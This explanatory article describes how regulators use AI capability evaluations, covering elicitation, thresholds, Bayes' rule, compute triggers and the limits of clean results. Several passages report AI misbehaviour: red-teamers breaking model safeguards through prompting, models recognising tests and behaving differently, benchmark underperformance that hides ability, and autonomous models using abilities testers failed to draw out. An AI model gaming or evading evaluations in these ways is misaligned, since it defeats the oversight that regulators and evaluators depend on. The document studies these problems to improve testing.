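# How regulators use AI capability evaluations: diagnosis, comparison and the risk of rankings

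## Capability evaluations and the two uses of a score

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, such as find flaws in software or answer questions about laboratory biology. Developers run these tests on their own models to measure progress. Governments now run them too, and some attach consequences to the results. Officials can use a result diagnostically or comparatively, and the two uses can lead to opposite decisions even when the score is the same. Diagnostic use means reading the result to identify one system's strengths, gaps and dangers, and so determine what people may use the system for. Comparative use means setting the result against those of other systems to see which is ahead.

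Three public bodies matter most here. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests leading models in partnership with their developers and drafts voluntary guidance on testing. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government launched in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (2024), tests advanced models but is not a regulator and does not aim to designate any system "safe". The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. These models can do many kinds of task, and companies build them into many products.

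### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run on many systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a physical mark from which surveyors measured elevations. In a simple early example, the UK institute compared language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% in two years.

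Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and a program usually does the grading. But *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automation encourages evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score, which may only be a stand-in for the ability they care about. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU.

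In red-teaming, domain experts probe a model to find out what it can do and to break its safeguards, the measures that make it refuse harmful requests. They have no fixed list of questions and can follow up whatever looks promising. When the UK institute tried this with the company Faculty AI, basic prompting broke the models' safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Such a finding is useful but hard to rank, because another expert, or the same one given another day, might have found something else. The term also covers two jobs that the International Network keeps separate: attacking safeguards, and judging whether a model performs specialised tasks at a professional level, which is the only one of the two that measures capability.

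A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people by comparing how well they do a task with the model and with existing tools, such as internet search. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) excludes such studies from its definition of a capability evaluation, because the model's help is an intervention and the researchers are estimating its effect on human subjects.

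An uplift study needs a comparison group of people working without the model. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK institute worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to assess whether language models make cyber-attacks easier for a novice. Experts split an attack into tasks and scored the models against expert performance on each one, but nobody measured how people did without a model. The exercise therefore gave a fair amount of evidence about what the models could do, but much less about how far they would help a novice.

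Regulators want all three kinds of evidence. The EU has a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate each risk they identify, for example through benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies.

Documents differ in what they mean by "evaluation". The International Network uses the word for a single set of tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the whole exercise. The second usage is clearer, because one evaluation may combine a benchmark with weeks of expert probing.

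### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a system's best performance. They may rewrite the prompts, supply tools such as a command line, train the model further, let it try several times and keep the best answer, or give it more computing time. Skipping this work can make a capable model look weak. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would.

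The computing budget alone can change a result substantially. Testers count it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* measures skill by time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On narrow cyber tasks, the horizon for frontier models was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. In one of the institute's simulated network attacks, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, no model succeeded without a budget of at least 30 million tokens. If a model is still improving when the budget runs out, its score is a lower bound on its ability.

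On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. Newer models gain more than older ones from extra computing, so the choice of cap also changes the gap between two models' scores. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for the same institute. They recommend reporting a curve of performance against computing budget, and comparing models only at matched budgets.

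Testers can also overstate a model's ability by adjusting the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, because this fits the method to those questions. The International Network recommends splitting the questions. As a rule of thumb, evaluators tune on 70–80% of them and take the score from the rest, which they do not look at while tuning.

The right amount of elicitation depends on how the score will be used. For a comparison, equal conditions seem the obvious choice, but they can still mislead. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a framework for designing benchmarks, points out that some models respond poorly to certain prompt formats, so a low score may reflect the format. For a diagnosis of danger, testers want to see each model's best performance, because a determined attacker would put in the same effort to get it. According to the Future of Life Institute's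 *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could manage.

The International Network would hold scoring constant in every case and standardise prompts and settings only as far as the purpose requires. The UK institute has sometimes accepted a less complete diagnosis to keep results comparable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the institute kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens in its cyber tests for this reason, and acknowledged that the cap limited the models' success.

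### Criterion-referenced and norm-referenced scores

Educational testers faced a similar choice more than sixty years ago. A norm-referenced score, such as a percentile, compares a test-taker with other test-takers, while a criterion-referenced score compares the test-taker with a fixed standard, such as a body of knowledge or a described skill. Robert Glaser set out the distinction in a 1963 article in *American Psychologist*. The term "criterion-referenced" had appeared a year earlier in a chapter he wrote with David Klaus, according to Glass's *Standards and Criteria* (1976).

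Glaser had a practical reason. During the Second World War he tested trainee bomber crews, and the military needed to fill a limited number of places with the best candidates. Percentiles worked well for that. Later he worked on teaching materials that their designers revised until nearly every student succeeded. Percentiles were no longer useful there, because ranking one near-perfect score above another meant nothing. He wanted a score that showed what a student could and could not do, regardless of how others did. The education researcher James Popham tells this story in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). AI testers have the same problem when a benchmark saturates, meaning the leading models all score so high that the test no longer separates them.

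In Popham's example, a student takes a spelling test on a sample from a list of 250 hard words and gets 90% right. The score means that the student has mastered about 90% of the list. It might also put the student at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how other students did. Popham insists that the labels apply to the interpretation of a score and never to the test. The same is true of AI evaluations, where one cyber benchmark can support either interpretation.

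Comparative use tends to rely on norm-referenced readings and diagnostic use on criterion-referenced ones, but there are exceptions. An official who asks whether a new model is more dangerous than one already on the market is making a diagnosis by comparing two models. Other models are also an unstable norm group, since a model near the top of the field in January can be in the middle by December without having changed. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) calls a population of models a very volatile reference point, given the pace of progress.

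It is also difficult to decide where to put the pass mark for a fixed standard. Glass complained that educators had come to treat Glaser's "criterion" as a cut-off score, when Glaser had meant the behaviour that gives each point on the scale its meaning. (Popham finds Glaser's 1963 article more ambiguous.) Glass thought experts could set cut-offs only arbitrarily. His evidence included two reading-test questions meant to check whether a child could recognise the letters "ir" in a word. Among second-grade pupils, 56% picked out "firm" and 88% picked out "girl". A pass mark of 8 out of 10 would therefore be hard to reach with questions like "firm" and easy with questions like "girl". Regulators face the same problem when they set a capability threshold, which is a level of ability fixed in advance at which a duty or restriction applies.

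### One pair of models, three verdicts

Suppose that two invented models take the same two tests, one in cybersecurity and one in medicine, each with a score out of 100.

| | Cyber | Medicine | Average, equal weights | Average, 70% cyber | Medical threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 75 | Fails |
| Model B | 70 | 65 | 67.5 | 68.5 | Passes |

With equal weights, B leads 67.5 to 65. If cyber carries 70% of the weight, A leads 75 to 68.5. They tie when the cyber weight is 5/9, or about 56%, because A's 20-point advantage in cyber then exactly offsets its 25-point deficit in medicine. Whoever builds the ranking has to decide how much cyber skill matters relative to medical skill, because the test results don't determine the correct weights. A hospital and an intelligence agency would choose differently.

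Against a medical threshold of 60, A fails and B passes, whatever the weights. Adding a third model that scores 95 and 80 would push both A and B down any ranking, but it would not change these results. The results do depend on the threshold, since both models would fail at 70 and pass at 35.

Thresholds avoid the weighting problem only when each ability has its own. Newton (2011), in *A level pass rates and the enduring myth of norm-referencing*, a study of English school examinations, distinguishes two ways of holding candidates to a standard that does not depend on their rank. Examiners can require a certain level in every part of a subject or a certain level overall. If the invented models had to reach an overall pass mark of 66, the result would depend on the weights. Only B would pass with equal weights, but both would pass with 70% of the weight on cyber. To set a threshold for each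 ability, regulators need a capability profile, which keeps separate scores for separate abilities, rather than an aggregate score, which combines them into one number.

### A model of ability and difficulty

Burden (2024) observes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a system scoring 80% on a test is probably better than one scoring 50%, but that neither percentage shows how capable the system is, because the questions may all have been trivial. Percentiles do not solve this problem. *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* objects that mental tests in general lack a fixed scale. If a test is standardised on children, for example, changing either the children or the questions changes the scale.

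Item response theory is a statistical answer to this. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tasks together, on one scale. In the simplest version each task has a single parameter, its difficulty, and the probability *p* that a test-taker succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of success, p, is one half. If the model has an ability of 1 and the task has a difficulty of 0, then p = 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. If the task has a difficulty of 2, p falls to about 0.27. The same model would therefore score about 73% on a test of the easier tasks and about 27% on a test of the harder ones, with no change in its ability.

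A weaker model with an ability of 0 scores 50% on the easier test and 12% on the harder one. The gap between the two models is therefore 23 percentage points on the easier test and 15 on the harder one, although the gap in ability is 1 in both cases. On every task, the stronger model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e, or about 2.7, times the weaker model's. This is why the method can place models on one scale even when they have taken different tests, provided that the tests share some tasks or some test-takers. Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, and set the zero point by convention.

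Both uses can draw on the same estimates. Subtracting one model's ability from another's gives a comparison, and setting a model's ability against the difficulty of known tasks is a first step toward a diagnosis. NIST has fitted related statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and estimated the difficulty of individual questions. CAISI uses item response theory to compare models.

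However, the simple formula makes the strong assumption that a test-taker with higher ability has a better chance on every task. Models A and B break this rule, since A does better in cyber and B in medicine. Pooling the two tests and fitting one ability to each model would hide B's advantage in medicine, which a hospital needs to know about. Each model would need a separate ability estimate for each domain.

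### What a regulator can decide on a score

A government can rest at least six kinds of decision on an evaluation result, and they ask different things of it.

| Decision | What the government does | What the result has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Further scrutiny | Orders or runs deeper tests | Whether the model might be near a level of concern |
| A duty | Places obligations on the developer | Whether the model has reached a capability threshold |
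| A refusal | Keeps the model off the market or out of some use | Whether the model is too dangerous, or too poor at the task |
| A limited permission | Allows a stated purpose, user group or setting | Whether the model is good enough there, with tolerable risks |
| A purchase | Picks a product for its own use | Which available model does the job best for the money |
| A public statement | Publishes what it found | Whatever it tells the public, about one model or several |

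A score can be least reliable when regulators use it only to decide what to examine more closely. The AI Safety Institute described its automated question sets as broad but shallow, good for a baseline and for pointing its experts in the right direction. A false alarm at that stage takes up some staff time. Scores used to impose duties must be more reliable, because duties bind a company. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether it is designated under the AI Act as a model with systemic risk, and that designation brings risk-management obligations.

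Either a low or a high score can be a reason to refuse permission. Model A's medical score of 40 is low enough to count against using it in a clinic, while its cyber score of 90 may be high enough to count against releasing it to everyone. A high score can also lead to restrictions instead of a refusal. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how developers who find that a model is very capable at hacking or biology may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. Similarly, the government can grant limited permission, accepting model A for defensive security work but not for patient care.

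Comparison is most naturally useful in purchasing, because the buyer has to choose between products. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement among the decisions that better testing should inform. Scores from tests that go to great lengths to elicit a model's full capability can mislead a buyer. A department that will run a model on a small budget gains little from knowing how it performs with 50 million tokens per task, although an official deciding whether the same model is too dangerous to release needs that information.

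Public statements are harder to classify. The AI Security Institute publishes results to show where AI capabilities stand across the whole field and where they may be heading. But when a government publishes scores for named models, readers can rank the models themselves.

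## The case for evaluations as regulatory evidence

Rules for powerful AI models have to specify which models they cover. Most models pose little danger, and duties such as risk assessment, tighter security and incident reporting cost money. Supporters of evaluations argue that these duties should apply to models that can do dangerous things, and that testing is the most direct way to identify those models. They accept that a test does not measure risk itself, which also depends on who uses a model, how well its safeguards hold and how prepared society is, but they argue that test results indicate risk better than most of what a regulator could measure before anyone gets hurt.

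### Compute as the first filter

The main rival measure is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a former US executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such thresholds and compares them with capability evaluations.

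More training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, so compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. Capability evaluations measure capability directly, so regulators who use them rely only on the last correlation, between capability and risk.

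Compute has practical advantages, though. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer might also build a model that does badly on a benchmark while keeping the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure, whereas cutting compute generally makes the model itself weaker. Heim and Koessler summarise the comparison in ratings that they call a first pass:

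| | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium |
| Available before training | Yes | No |
| Available before release | Yes | Yes |
| Ease of outside verification | High | Medium |

They conclude from this that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the government and evaluate the model. The evaluation results should then help determine which safeguards the developer needs, and the developer should be able to drop any precautions that prove unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the platforms that must assess their risks. So even in this defence of compute thresholds,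 evaluations have the more consequential role.

The case for the second filter has become stronger since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually used around 1% as much compute. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can fail, because reinforcement learning, a later kind of training, and the compute a model uses when it runs have both become more important. The UK institute's cyber tests illustrate the importance of run-time compute, since models did far better with larger token budgets.

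*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing training-compute regime ties any duty to the compute used to run a model. It also cites research on four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use more compute when running it.

Outside verification is also weaker in practice than the "high" rating suggests. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on figures that companies report and have no independent technical way to check them.

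Few people conclude that regulators should drop compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using it alone but accepts that it may work as a cheap initial screen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make compute the main trigger for pausing AI development, because evaluations for dangerous capabilities do not cover unknown ways a model could fail. This is a good reason not to rely on evaluations alone, but a compute figure does not show what the unknown danger is, and the same proposal needs broad capability evaluations to recalibrate its threshold as training becomes more efficient.

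### What a result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change an official's estimate of a risk. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that don't.

Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the ability, and 90 of these would test positive. Of the 900 without it, 45 would also test positive. So 90 of the 135 positive results would be correct, and a positive result raises the probability that a model has the ability from 10% to about 67%. The other 865 models would test negative, including 10 that have the ability, so a negative result lowers the probability to about 1.2%.

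The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this result if the model has the ability, divided by the chance of getting it if the model does not. For a positive result it is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 9 by 18 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67% that the model has the ability.

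If the test detects only 50% of dangerous models, perhaps because testers put little work into elicitation, a positive result raises the probability of danger to about 53% and a negative one lowers it only to about 5.5%. The lower detection rate weakens the negative result more than the positive one. A negative result now cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 1.9, down from 9.5.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses likelihood ratios to defend safety testing against the charge that it is nearly worthless. If an unacceptable model would give harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers shifts the odds by a factor of about 14 towards the acceptable model. A clean result shifts the odds far less when the harm is much rarer. Kaur also shows why a high rate of successful attacks is not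 enough to make a test useful. If a red team's method succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, a failed attack provides no evidence about which kind of model was tested.

The starting probability matters as much as the test. If officials tested every model on the market and only 1% had the dangerous ability, a model that tested positive on the better test would have about a 15% chance of having it, because false alarms would outnumber correct detections by more than five to one. This is another reason to apply a compute filter first. If the filter raised the share of dangerous models among those tested from 1% to 10%, the chance after a positive result would rise to 67%.

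A second test can also help. A second positive result raises the probability from 67% to 97% if the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's. Two benchmarks with similar tasks would probably have similar errors, so the increase would be smaller.

Officials rarely know a test's detection rate, and it isn't a fixed property of the test. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model danger as a single scale with tests spread along it. Evaluators take the highest level that any test demonstrates, which is a lower bound on the model's true level. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is

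1 − e^(−k × distance past the threshold)

where *k* is the sensitivity of the tests. With *k* = 1, testers have a 50% chance of noticing a model that is 0.7 units past the threshold and a 90% chance with one that is 2.3 units past it. Both detection rates in the example above could therefore come from the same set of tests. A regulator that wants a timely warning should set its threshold somewhat below the level it actually fears.

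### Rule-in and rule-out thresholds

Most evaluations produce a score, and someone has to decide which scores count as positive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for how developers should report benchmark evaluations of chemical and biological dangers. One of its 28 criteria is that developers should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a worrying ability. A score past a "rule-in" threshold gives high confidence that the ability is present at a concerning level, and a score below a "rule-out" threshold gives high confidence that it is not.

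The standard includes a worked example, a multiple-choice test on solving problems in the laboratory. Novices with an undergraduate science degree score 60%, which serves as the rule-out threshold. Picking an answer from a list is probably much easier than helping someone at a laboratory bench, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert-level skill. The test has no rule-in threshold. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and it leads to further testing.

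Bayes' rule shows the difference. The table uses the same 10% starting probability and adds two invented tests, an easy one for ruling the ability out and a hard one for ruling it in.

| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after a positive | Probability after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Original test, weaker detection | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |
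| Easy test | 99% | 40% | 22% | 0.2% |
| Hard test | 30% | 0.5% | 87% | 7.3% |

Almost every dangerous model passes the easy test, so failing it is strong evidence that a model is not dangerous, but many harmless models pass it too. Passing the hard test is strong evidence of danger because few harmless models can do it, though failing it is only weak evidence of safety. A regulator could use the easy test to decide which models to leave alone and the hard test to support a restriction.

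McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to set these thresholds before they run the test. Otherwise, a developer whose model scores 63% has a motive to decide that concern begins at 70%. Moving the threshold after seeing the score would also make the probabilities in the table inapplicable, because each detection rate and false-alarm rate is calculated for a particular threshold.

Developers therefore get full credit under the standard only if they say whether they fixed the score ranges before or after the test. They should also state what evidence would have overturned their overall conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In one sample text, a developer has told the British and American testing institutes that it will move a model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold, including that the model beats the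 average human expert on two or more benchmarks and that it raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Developers may still change their interpretation later, but they should say so.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, reach the same view from experience at Pattern Labs, a company that designs cybersecurity evaluations. They would rather have experts argue about a threshold while designing a test than during the final assessment, when a decision depends on it. If a test misses a dangerous ability, people may release a model they should have held back. If the test is too strict, it leads to needless restrictions, and people may no longer trust it when a real danger appears.

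Fixing a threshold early makes it harder to adjust later, and companies know in advance which results will bring new duties. The threshold may still be wrong, and Glass's complaint about arbitrary cut-offs still applies.

### How much testing a regulator can require

EU law requires regulators to act proportionately, which limits how much testing they can demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, work out what this principle means for AI. Their article, published in *Science*, grew out of workshops that the EU AI Office held. The two lead authors work at the Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

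Under the principle, a required evaluation has to meet three conditions:

- **Suitable:** it provides enough information about the risk. The article's criteria are that the evaluation is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- **Necessary:** no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, computing and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model.
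- **Balanced:** the burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information, given how risky the model seems and how large the company is.

The article applies these conditions to the case of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, and compares three existing evaluations. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and gives the most reliable statistics, but it appears to cost the most.

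Each of the three evaluations provides a level of information that the others cannot provide with less burden, so all three can pass the necessity test. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and ask for the others only if there are signs of higher risk. In STREAM's terms, the first test can rule danger out, and the regulator would require stronger evidence only where it fails to do so.

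Developers already follow a similar sequence, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum report on industry practice. They may first check whether a new model is weaker than one they have already judged safe. If it isn't, they can test it for particular skills that an attacker could not succeed without, such as laboratory technique. The most demanding method is to simulate large parts of an attack, with and without the model's help.

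The *Science* article lacks a way to measure how informative an evaluation is. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that no single metric is enough, and that weighing information against burden ultimately requires a normative judgment. A regulator and a company can use the framework to identify the questions they need to argue about, but they would still have to settle those questions themselves.

### The dual-trigger proposal

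*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes using two kinds of test to decide which models pose systemic risk under the AI Act. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and does not represent the Commission's position.

The two triggers are general capability and performance on safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful outputs or behaves dangerously. Vanschoren adds the benchmarks because high capability does not always mean high risk. A model less capable than the leading ones might still readily help with a cyber-attack, and a general knowledge test would not reveal this. On AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, many models had failure rates above 10%.

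Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) designed the capability trigger in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the trigger combines general benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and programming into a weighted score. Officials don't have to choose the weights by hand, because they come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. But the weights reflect how scores vary across models, which may have little to do with how dangerous each ability is.

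Vanschoren suggests two tiers of testing to keep costs down. The first would cover every general-purpose model, with cheap capability tests and some checks for manipulation and loss of human control. The second would add targeted safety benchmarks on dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons for models that exceed a capability threshold, show warning signs in those checks or are meant for high-risk uses.

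The proposed tiers could miss a general-purpose model that falls below the capability threshold but is unusually helpful with dangerous biology. Nobody would run the biology test unless the developer intended the model for a sensitive field, even though the second trigger is meant to catch such models. Adding a short set of biology and cyber questions to the first tier would narrow this gap.

Safety benchmarks are also less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren describes safety benchmarks for cybersecurity as fairly well developed, but those for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage.

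The proposal also differs from Heim and Koessler's on the initial filter. Vanschoren would give every general-purpose model a cheap test, whereas Heim and Koessler rule out capability evaluations at this stage because regulators need a measure that is easy to obtain early on. The two approaches are compatible. Regulators can use compute to justify precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft, and then rely on cheap tests once there is a model to test.

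### Regulating without tests

Without evaluations, a government could act on company statements, compute figures or incident reports. Company statements are the cheapest option, and developers know their own models best, but their published reports leave out much of what an outsider would need to check their claims. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. These reports were among the most detailed available at the time, but none gave a sample benchmark question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have proved the company's conclusions wrong.

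Such omissions can hide real progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 appeared no better at virology than an earlier model, o1, because both scored 59% on a test in which they had to pick a single correct answer. The test's designers later ran the harder version they recommend, which requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

Regulators could not tell from compute figures which dangers a model poses. If Models A and B from the earlier example had used the same training compute, a rule based on compute alone would treat them identically, although A is much better at cyber tasks. Such a rule would also miss capable models that stay under its compute threshold.

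Incidents are the most direct evidence of risk, because they involve actual harm. Heim and Koessler object that they come too late, especially when the harm is large and irreversible. A lack of incidents is also weak evidence of safety when a model is new or the harm is rare. But incidents can reveal dangers that no tester thought to look for, which is where evaluations are weakest. Evaluators can then write a test for the danger and run it on the next model before its release.

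## The case against resting approval on evaluations

Officials who restrict a model after a test usually rely on a positive result, meaning that testers found a dangerous ability, while those who approve a model because of a test usually rely on a clean result, meaning that testers looked for one and found nothing. Critics argue that a clean result may only reflect weak testing, that common benchmarks miss the dangers regulators name, and that benchmarks lose value as models improve. They also argue that testing can leave outsiders to prove danger when companies should be proving safety. These are good reasons not to treat a clean result as clearance but, with some exceptions, weaker reasons against restricting a model after a positive result.

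### Lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can put a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with better elicitation, and testers have no principled way to tell when they have elicited its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

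Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Researchers on Project Naptime later gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A regulator that approved every model scoring below 50% would have approved GPT-4 Turbo based on the first result and stopped it based on the second.

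Models can also learn from material in the prompt. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task may look safe, but a user's instructions or examples could help it succeed.

The problem is more manageable when the danger is misuse by people. Testers then have to get more out of the model than any attacker could, but they don't have to find its true limit. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model specifically for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or someone steals them. A hostile state might also match the testers' skill. When the danger is a model acting on its own, testers have to get close to its true limit, because it might use abilities that they failed to draw out. Evaluators told NPR in September 2026 that models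 can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

Outside testers often have little time for elicitation. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state what their clean results depend on. When the model already exists, a clean result depends on at least three assumptions, which are easier to defend for misuse than for autonomous action:

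| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant route to harm | Possible to justify if they can find every route an attacker could | Harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task | Possible to justify with enough expertise in the field | Unclear how, because the model may succeed in a way that doesn't need the tested skill |
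| Testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability | Possible to justify if testers have better access than attackers | Currently unclear how |

Developers also use tests to argue that their next model will be safe. They look for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This argument depends on seven assumptions. Developers must have anticipated the threats that the next model could pose, their tasks must measure the precursors, and their elicitation must be good enough to reveal them. The dangerous ability must be impossible without the precursors, and it must appear long enough after them for testers to notice the warning. Finally, developers must track everything that raises capability, including compute, data and algorithms, and forecast accurately from it. Barnett and Thiergart think the tracking may be feasible if developers report honestly,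 but they don't think anyone can currently justify assuming that the precursors are necessary or that they appear early enough.

Under their proposal, developers would publish and justify their assumptions, and outside experts would review both the assumptions and the justifications. Regulators could halt development if a test revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. The two researchers think many of these assumptions fail this standard today, so the proposal would probably stop much frontier development.

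A less demanding response is to treat a clean result as partial evidence. In the earlier calculation, a clean result on even the weaker test roughly halved the probability of danger. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is about the detection rate, which nobody can know without knowing how good the elicitation was. Testers can still support a narrower claim, for example that skilled people with a stated budget and level of access failed to get dangerous help from the model. An official could use that claim to decide on a limited release, and would have to reassess the decision when better tools appeared.

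A positive result doesn't depend on perfect elicitation, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves want such results to trigger restrictions. But they worry that the trigger could come too late, because a powerful model that pursued its own aims could do harm during training or internal use, before any release test. They therefore treat a positive result as the latest point at which someone must act, and advise against waiting for it.

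Clean results are also becoming harder to obtain. In January 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cited Lawrence Chan of the evaluation nonprofit METR as saying that AI companies implicitly relied on low scores to justify releases. Buck Shlegeris, another evaluation researcher, predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. His prediction looks right for cybersecurity, given the UK institute's finding that frontier models can complete tasks that take an expert many hours. A developer whose model has a dangerous ability has to argue instead that its safeguards will prevent misuse. The lower-bound problem applies to that argument too, because a red team that fails to break the safeguards hasn't shown that nobody can.

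### Gaps in what benchmarks cover

Good elicitation doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared popular benchmarks with the EU code of practice, which lists capabilities and propensities that can contribute to large-scale harm. The comparison covered 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (to present false information as fact).

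The researchers reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies reported. They chose five whose questions might bear on the code and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 with every capability and propensity that each question tested. The researchers then tested three language models on the labelling task and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels best matched the experts', to label all the questions. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

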